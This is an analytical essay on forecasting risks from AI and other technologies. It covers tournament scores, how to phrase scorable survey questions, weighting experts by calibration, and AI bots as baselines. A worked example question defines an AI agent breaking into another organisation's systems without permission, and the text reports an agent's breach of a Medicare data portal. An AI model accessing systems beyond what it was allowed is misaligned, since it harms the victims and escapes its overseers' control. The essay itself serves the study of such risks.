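Participants' largest errors about AI were underestimates of its progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
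| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These percentages should be judged differently from ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, because the predicted scores could have fallen anywhere in a range. If each figure is the probability of a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would average 24.6% or less only about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time. But the same advances in language models led to all four results, so the participants may have made one large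 mistake rather than four separate ones.

An earlier exercise had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of AI benchmark scores that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The researchers' improvement fits Rae and Alexander's conclusion that experience builds skill where people get clear feedback, although the superforecasters had feedback too. In 2016, AI researchers also predicted that the main achievements in mathematics would come decades later than they did.

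Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about carbon capture.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about these two climate technologies. The similar overall scores may hide such differences, and including more questions about AI benchmarks would probably have favoured the experts.

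### Why the scores do not settle the dispute about 2100

The organisers had hoped that the early results would show whose forecasts for 2100 deserved more trust. They ranked participants by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the rankings with the participants' views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A likely reason is that participants with different forecasts for 2100 often had similar forecasts for 2024. Morris, writing with the institute before the scoring, noted that experts and superforecasters had given similar answers to many of the short-range questions. If an alarmed participant and a relaxed one both give an event a 30% chance, they get the same score whether or not it happens. If they instead give it 60% and 20%, and it happens, someone who was undecided between them would be 75% confident in the alarmed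 one's view (0.6/0.8). The tournament had few questions on which the two sides disagreed that sharply.

The lack of an observed correlation therefore doesn't show that both views about 2100 are equally plausible, or that short-range skill is useless for longer forecasts. The tournament could also have missed a weak correlation. With at most 169 participants, the standard error of a correlation is at least about 0.08, so the data could not reliably distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 from zero.

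The AI results count against any superforecaster whose low estimate of the danger depended on slow progress. They are weaker evidence for the experts' view of AI risk in general, even though the experts were closer on all four benchmarks and also more worried. The organisers had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and Karger said their short-range forecasts hardly differed. Before the scoring, he had predicted that the results would be little help in judging who was right in the long run.

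The two sides may disagree less about what AI will be able to do than about its consequences. In a later project, 22 people each spent 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important thinking by then. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together, but they expected the answer to the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

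### Few of the known results concerned harm

The institute's summary highlights six outcomes, none of them harms. Four concern AI's abilities, one the cost of hydrogen, and one the amount of carbon dioxide captured. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons and nuclear weapons, but the summary doesn't give a separate score for harms.

As with Lugar's survey, such a score could not measure discrimination if none of the harms occurred. Williams expected two of the biological questions to resolve in 2024, one about mRNA vaccines and one about malaria deaths. Malaria deaths are a harm, but they come from an old disease rather than a new technology.

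The questions due in 2030 should provide a better test. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies by then, each with at least 10,000 deaths. Other questions ask about nuclear weapons that cause significant casualties. The groups clearly disagreed on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that machines with human-like general intelligence exist. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

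### Social scientists and simple rules

A larger 2023 study found that social scientists also struggled to beat simple rules. Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked teams to forecast changes in American society, including political polarisation, life satisfaction, racial bias and the mood of social media posts. The teams received past data and made monthly forecasts for a year, starting in May 2020. In the first round, 86 teams submitted 359 sets of forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 sets, using newer data.

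On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as using the historical average or extending a straight line. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Combining the public's forecasts probably made them more accurate, as it did for the XPT participants, so the result doesn't show that a typical member of the public was as accurate as a typical scientist.

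Scientists were more accurate if they had studied the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on earlier data. The last two habits bring a forecaster closer to the simple rules. The scientists' extra knowledge gave them no overall advantage, even though the study began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when past data might have been an unusually poor guide.

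Both studies suggest that a survey of experts should include a simple forecast for comparison wherever past figures exist to base one on.

### What a 76% success rate means

Other researchers have checked predictions made decades ahead, but usually by counting how many came true. In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory reviewed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated them 76% accurate overall. In 2002, Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967 and found that fewer than half had occurred by the end of the century.

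The difference between 76% and less than half doesn't show that forecasters had improved. Albright found that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications had come true, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than forecasts about physical effects. A list can therefore score better just by including more predictions about computers. Both lists in the table have the same success rates, 80% for computing and 40% for everything else.

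| List of 100 predictions | Computing predictions that come true | Other predictions that come true | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 about computing, 75 about other fields | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| 75 about computing, 25 about other fields | 60 | 10 | 70% |

Vague predictions add to the uncertainty. Kahn and Wiener's first prediction, that lasers would have many uses, would have been hard to get wrong. Their prediction of artificial moons to light large areas at night was specific enough to fail, and it did. Counting each prediction equally gives the laser prediction as much credit as a surprising one that comes true.

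Judges also have to decide how to score predictions that come partly true. Suppose that 40 of 100 predictions clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are debatable. The success rate is 40% if the judges count the debatable cases as failures, 55% if they give half credit and 70% if they count them as successes. Judges who agree on all the facts could therefore report very different success rates. The success rate also leaves out anything the forecasters failed to predict.

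## How to write an AI risk survey that can be scored

Most disputes about old predictions arise because nobody settled beforehand what would count as a success. A new survey about AI can avoid many of these disputes by defining success in advance. For example, many respondents in 2026 would agree that "AI agents will cause serious harm". An AI agent is software built on a general-purpose AI model that takes several actions in a row without a person approving each one. The prediction is so vague that a single deleted file could make it true, yet people could still dispute it after a disaster.

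### From a worry to a question

The table turns the worry into a scorable question in seven steps.

| Part | Choice | Dispute that it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent enters, changes or disables another organisation's computer system, without permission and without anyone having told it to | Whether a break-in that a criminal ordered counts |
| Threshold | At least $100 million in direct losses, meaning repairs, lost sales and compensation | Whether a fall in share prices counts |
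| Place | The organisations that lose the money are in Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States | Whether judges must search in countries that publish little |
| Deadline | The agent acts between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 | Whether an incident that comes to light in 2030 counts |
| Source | A court, a government agency, the developer or the victim confirms the facts in public by 31 December 2030 | Whether an anonymous leak is enough |
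| Judge | Three people, named before the survey opens, who did not answer it and do not work for an AI developer | Whether the organisers can mark their own survey |
| Disputes | The majority decides and publishes its reasons; if a source gives a range of losses, the midpoint counts; without a published figure, the answer is "no" | What happens when the evidence is incomplete |

The question then reads, "What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, an AI agent will enter, change or disable another organisation's computer system without permission or instructions to do so, and cause at least $100 million in direct losses?" The rules in the table go below the question.

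*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also requires exact conditions, a date and a source in its template for writing forecasting questions from news articles. A survey about harm needs the judge and the rule for disputes as well, because the facts about an incident are often incomplete. Even then, the wording will leave gaps, such as whether fifty small break-ins caused by the same faulty update count as one incident. (They should, since they have one cause.) Booker and colleagues advise trying the questions on a friendly expert first, which is an easy way to find such gaps.

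The precise question is also narrower than the original worry, because it leaves out deaths, attacks that people order, and anything in India or Brazil. The organisers therefore need several questions, and they should list the parts of the worry that no question covers.

### Scoring three respondents

Suppose a worried respondent answers 60%, a moderate one 15% and a sceptic 2%.

| Respondent | Answer | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
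|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Sceptic | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

If there is no such incident, the sceptic gets the best score. But one question is weak evidence of who has the best judgement, because the worried respondent had also given that outcome a 40% chance. A fourth respondent who wrote only "very concerned" would get no score whether or not an incident occurred.

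A survey can be scored more fairly if it asks about several levels of damage. In the next table, the costliest incident by the end of 2029 costs $30 million, which meets the two lower thresholds but not the two higher ones.

| Forecast | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 95% | 85% | 60% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Moderate | 80% | 50% | 15% | 3% | 0.08 |
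| Sceptic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.33 |
| Simple baseline | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.22 |

The sceptic gave the best answer at the $100 million threshold but had the worst overall score. If the survey had used only one threshold, the organisers' choice of threshold could have decided who looked right. But all four answers concern one incident, so they are much weaker evidence than answers about four unrelated harms.

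The last row shows a simple baseline forecast, which the organisers would calculate from past losses and publish before the survey opens. The moderate respondent's score is 65% lower than the baseline's, and the sceptic's is 46% higher. Unless the organisers fix the baseline in advance, critics and defenders can each pick a convenient one later. The 5% forecast that did much better than Lugar's experts, for example, was chosen with hindsight.

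### Choosing the list of harms

A respondent who rates every harm as likely will correctly predict most of the harms that occur. Organisers can help to expose this habit by including decoys, which are harms that sound plausible but that specialists outside the panel consider very unlikely before the deadline, such as a wave of burglaries by small robots. If a panel gives the real harms an average probability of 30% and the decoys 28%, it can barely tell them apart. The organisers should tell respondents that the list contains decoys, and should score them like any other harm, because the specialists may be wrong about them.

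A comparison list tests whether the harms a panel chooses occur more often than others. If the panel picks the harms it considers most important, the organisers can draw others at random from a large catalogue, such as the 1,725 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues started from, and have the same judges check which harms on each list occurred. Both lists need to be long. If 8 of 20 chosen harms occur and 3 of 20 comparison harms do, the gap is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 60 harms on each list and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 8 points and the gap is convincing.

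Neither list measures what everyone overlooked. To measure that, the organisers can ask the panel how many of the ten costliest AI incidents by the end of 2029 will count as "other harm", meaning they fit none of the survey's categories. Suppose the panel gives each incident a 5% chance of being "other harm", and the judges later classify four of the ten that way. If the incidents were independent, that would happen only about once in a thousand times, so the panel had overestimated how complete its list was. The categories need tight definitions, or the judges will be able to fit almost any surprise into one of them.

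The organisers should also publish every respondent's answers, with a code in place of the name, so that later researchers can check whether each person was consistent and try ways of combining the answers that the organisers did not think of. Lugar did not publish individual answers, which limited what Booker and colleagues could learn from his survey.

### Asking what a policy would change

A warning may fail to come true because governments acted on it, so respondents should give one probability for a world with a particular policy and one for a world without it. The survey should define the policy as precisely as the harm. "Better regulation" is too vague, but "a federal law in force by 1 January 2028 that requires outside audits of the most capable AI models" might be precise enough.

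Respondents should also say how likely the policy is, which allows a check on their consistency. Someone who gives the law a 30% chance, and puts the harm at 5% with the law and 15% without it, should put the overall chance of harm at

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) put questions of this kind to 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The median expert also thought that a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter. They gave the network a 15% chance of being set up, or 25% if someone spent $500 million promoting it.

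A funder can use answers like these for a rough calculation. For someone who held all of those median views, the $500 million would lower the risk by 0.10 × 0.25 × 5%, or 0.125 percentage points. With 10 million deaths at stake, that would avoid 12,500 deaths on average, at about $40,000 each.

If a survey asks how likely a harm is with a policy and without it, only the forecast for the world that occurs can be scored. The difference between the two forecasts is also not always the effect of the policy. A government might pass an audit law because its advisers expect trouble, so harm could be more likely in the world with the law even if the law helps. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking respondents to imagine that chance decided whether the law passed, but then nobody can score either answer.

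### Ranges, reasons and numbers

Much of Booker and colleagues' advice is about getting an expert's real opinion. They recommend asking people only about their own fields, and breaking a broad question into parts, then letting the expert revise the broad answer. They suggest a scale in powers of ten for very small chances, because an expert can't mark a chance of one in 100,000 on a scale from 0% to 100%. They prefer interviews to postal questionnaires because an interviewer can notice when an expert is answering a slightly different question, but interviews cost more and the interviewer may influence the answers.

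They also want experts to give a low and a high estimate as well as their best one. This works well for quantities, such as the money people will lose to AI-assisted fraud in 2028. It is less useful for a single event, since the Brier score needs one number. Booker and colleagues suggest that Lugar's experts would have looked more accurate if they had given ranges, but anyone can look accurate by giving a wide enough range, so a fair score also has to reward narrow ranges.

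They end by doubting that researchers should ask for the probability of such attacks at all, because people estimate probabilities badly and the results are unlikely to bring policymakers together. They would rather ask, for instance, what the most likely path to nuclear war is. Williams and colleagues take the opposite view. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs put its chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Another 2018 study found that numerical forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad bands.

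An expert's account of how a disaster might unfold is often more useful to someone designing a precaution than a probability such as 7%. But without a probability, nobody can find out that the expert was wrong. A survey can collect both if it asks fewer questions.

### Weighting experts by test questions

The Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, rewards ranges that are both reliable and narrow. Each expert first answers test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above the highest.

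Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the arithmetic. With N test questions, the mismatch between the observed shares sₖ and the expected shares pₖ is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The table shows the scores of three invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

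| Expert | True answers below the lowest value, in the two middle bands, and above the highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| Slightly overconfident | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges were, and experts below a cut-off get no weight. A very overconfident expert would therefore hardly count, however narrow their ranges.

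Overconfidence of this kind is common. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the record to 49 studies with 530 experts. They weighted each expert's answers by performance on about 80% of the test questions and compared results on the rest. The weighted combination had a better overall score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, as its average calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54).

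Cooke and colleagues also show why averaging experts' best guesses is a bad method. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533 because a few were very high, as also happened in Lugar's survey. When the researchers instead combined the experts' full ranges and took the middle value, the result was close to 200, even with every expert weighted equally.

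Critics doubt that skill on test questions carries over to the questions that matter. Rae and Alexander report that Bolger and Rowe think the tests mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little but is well calibrated can get more weight than a knowledgeable but overconfident expert. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think it disappears when the topic changes. His data support him for questions of the same kind, since the questions he held back came from the same studies. But the data can't show that people who are well calibrated about this year's fraud figures are also well calibrated about a catastrophe.

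Test questions about AI could also be too closely related. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that the Classical Method probably needs more than ten test questions. But if ten questions are all about benchmark scores, one unexpected advance could make a well-calibrated expert miss all ten. Calleo estimated that in three social science studies with questions related in this way, the 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Organisers should therefore mix subjects, for example by asking about fraud complaints, court cases and software faults as well as benchmarks.

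### Reports are not harms

A well-worded question can still be scored wrongly if the source used to resolve it is poor. The obvious sources for AI harms are public incident databases, which mostly collect news stories. The best known, the AI Incident Database, added 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Harm may have grown by that much, but journalists may also have become more interested in AI. If 500 harms occur every year and the share that reaches the press rises from 20% to 40%, the count doubles from 100 to 200. A database may also give a silly chatbot reply and a fatal crash one entry each. The databases are useful for finding cases that judges should examine, but if a question resolves on the number of entries, experts are partly forecasting press coverage.

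Disclosure can also come late. According to *Information Age*, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government was not told until September. If a survey had asked in January whether an AI agent would break into a government system by the end of June, anyone scoring it on 1 July would have recorded a "no" and given bad scores to the people who had correctly said it was likely. The question about agents therefore allows a year after its deadline for the facts to come out.

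Waiting longer to score a forecast doesn't help if nobody publishes the facts. A developer that reports its agents' misbehaviour will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't, and respondents have to forecast the reporting as well as the harm. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of a qualifying incident, and a 50% chance that anyone would confirm it, should answer 20%. Survey designers should explain this and ask for both probabilities, because a reader who sees only the 20% will underestimate how much danger the respondent sees. Laws that require companies to report incidents would make the scores more trustworthy.

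### Harms too rare to score

Forecasts of catastrophes that may not happen for decades remain hard to score even with better sources. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 5%. The table shows how slowly years without the disaster shift the odds toward the lower estimate, for an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right.

| Years without the disaster | Probability if the risk is 1% a year | Probability if the risk is 5% a year | Observer's confidence in the 1% view |
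|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 78% |
| 72 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 95% |

Ten years without a disaster provide little evidence about which adviser to trust, and no government can wait 72 years to find out. A disaster within the first ten years would be more informative, raising confidence in the 5% view to 81%, but by then the harm would have happened. Surveys can gather evidence a little faster by asking about many different rare harms at once. Watching seven unrelated harms for ten years provides almost as much evidence as watching one harm for 72, although AI harms are usually related.

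A survey can also ask about precursor events, which are less harmful and more common than a disaster and likely to come before one. Suppose one expert gives a precursor a 60% chance of occurring within three years, another gives it 30%, and an observer starts out equally confident in both. The observer's confidence in the first expert should rise to 67% if the precursor occurs, and confidence in the second should rise to 64% if it doesn't. Either result is better evidence of which expert to trust than ten years without a disaster.

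Williams and colleagues asked experts about several precursors to nuclear war. The median expert put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert also gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, and thought this would raise the risk by half. Some other events, such as another North Korean nuclear test, would not change the median forecast, so organisers should leave events like these out of their surveys.

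The weak point of using precursors is their link to the disaster. By 2031 anyone will be able to check whether China invaded Taiwan, but not whether an invasion doubled the risk. A precursor can also make a disaster less likely. The Medicare breach, for example, may lead governments and developers to restrict what agents can do. Two people can also agree about every precursor but disagree about what follows. The worried and sceptical forecasters of AI risk agreed about how capable machines would become, but disagreed about what would happen as a result.

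Organisers can also score respondents on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did for its questions about 2100. This can reward careful work now, but it also rewards shared mistakes. Organisers could instead ask respondents to predict what the same panel will say in three years. A respondent who expects bad news then has a reason to say so, even if nobody else on the panel expects it yet. But the panel could still be wrong in three years, so a good score would show only that the respondent had predicted the panel's opinion.

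### A study of AI and biological attacks

The Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these techniques in its 2025 study of biological risk. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The respondents then considered 13 possible AI capabilities. The median expert put the chance at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments.

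Most respondents did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a non-profit, the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about a capability in their own field. This error could be shown only because the survey included a dated question about the test.

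The respondents also estimated how much safeguards would help. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Someone deciding on precautions can use that comparison if it is roughly right.

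These estimates will be hard to check against events. The probability that 2028 passes without the harm is 99.7% on the lower estimate and 98.5% on the higher one, so a year without it would barely help an observer choose between them. An observer who started undecided would need about 243 such years in a row to become 95% confident in the lower estimate. The test result also doesn't show that the risk has now reached 1.5%. The test was written, and a model that answers questions about experiments may still be of limited help to a novice in the lab. The experts might also give a different figure now that the capability is real.

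### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks a large group new questions, so its members can get feedback, which most experts on new technologies lack. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers about science and medicine from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and researchers at policy institutes.

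*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. If it happens by then, a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, whether the solution comes in 2026 or 2039. A score for one distant date therefore doesn't measure errors of timing, so forecasts for nearer dates are a better test.

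Many recent forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd found that his own forecasts had been too slow.

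Some LEAP questions are harder to resolve. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises one that asked respondents to choose between scenarios. Even the slow-progress scenario included household robots, which forecasters on Metaculus, answering a similar question, expected in mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than the slowest scenario described had no option to choose. Pew and Elon had the same problem when they combined several claims in one scenario.

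LEAP's fifth report, in February 2026, covered when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions that the institute uses to compare the two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes the institute's short summary for making superforecasters sound more confident in AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but Booker and colleagues also warn that readers repeat the simplest version of a result and drop the caveats.

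LEAP has much better dates and definitions than most earlier surveys of AI researchers, but its subject matter makes it a weak guide to danger. The second report was about science and medicine. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the fourth covered AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centres. Accurate answers to such questions would show who understands AI's progress, but give only indirect evidence about who can predict its harms. Adding a few questions like the one about agents would take little extra work, since the panel already exists.

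### AI systems as a cheap baseline

AI systems can now answer many forecasting questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Period | Bots' average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

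*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap between the professionals and the bots was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be 6 points better. Even that gap would be much smaller than the 20 points of a year earlier. The best individual people kept a small lead, with professionals taking the top four places and six of the top ten.

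Other comparisons have had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. These results are more reliable than earlier claims based on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that in such tests, information about the outcome can leak into what the AI system sees.

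Bots would appeal to survey organisers mainly because they are cheaper than human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. With bots, organisers could get forecasts on hundreds of questions on the day the survey opens and seal them until the deadline. They would need to record the model and instructions used. They would also need to choose bots by past accuracy, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer comparison scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. An expert panel that could not beat a few good bots would still provide reasons and ideas, but its probabilities would add little.

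Bots are a less certain baseline for catastrophes. The spring 2026 questions resolved within about five months, and one was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March (*FutureEval Spring Results*). Skill at such questions may not carry over to disasters that have never happened, and critics make the same objection to Cooke's test questions. A survey about policy would also need conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the abilities that researchers have yet to establish. The bots have read much of what the experts have written, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Organisers should not rely on an AI company's model alone to forecast whether that company's agents will cause harm.

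A survey should therefore compare the experts' forecasts with a simple statistical baseline as well as with the bots' forecasts. If the experts beat the bots but not the baseline, the bots were a poor standard for that question. Beating both on a long list of harms, with the judges and rules fixed beforehand, would be better evidence that experts can foresee the harms of AI than any survey has yet produced.
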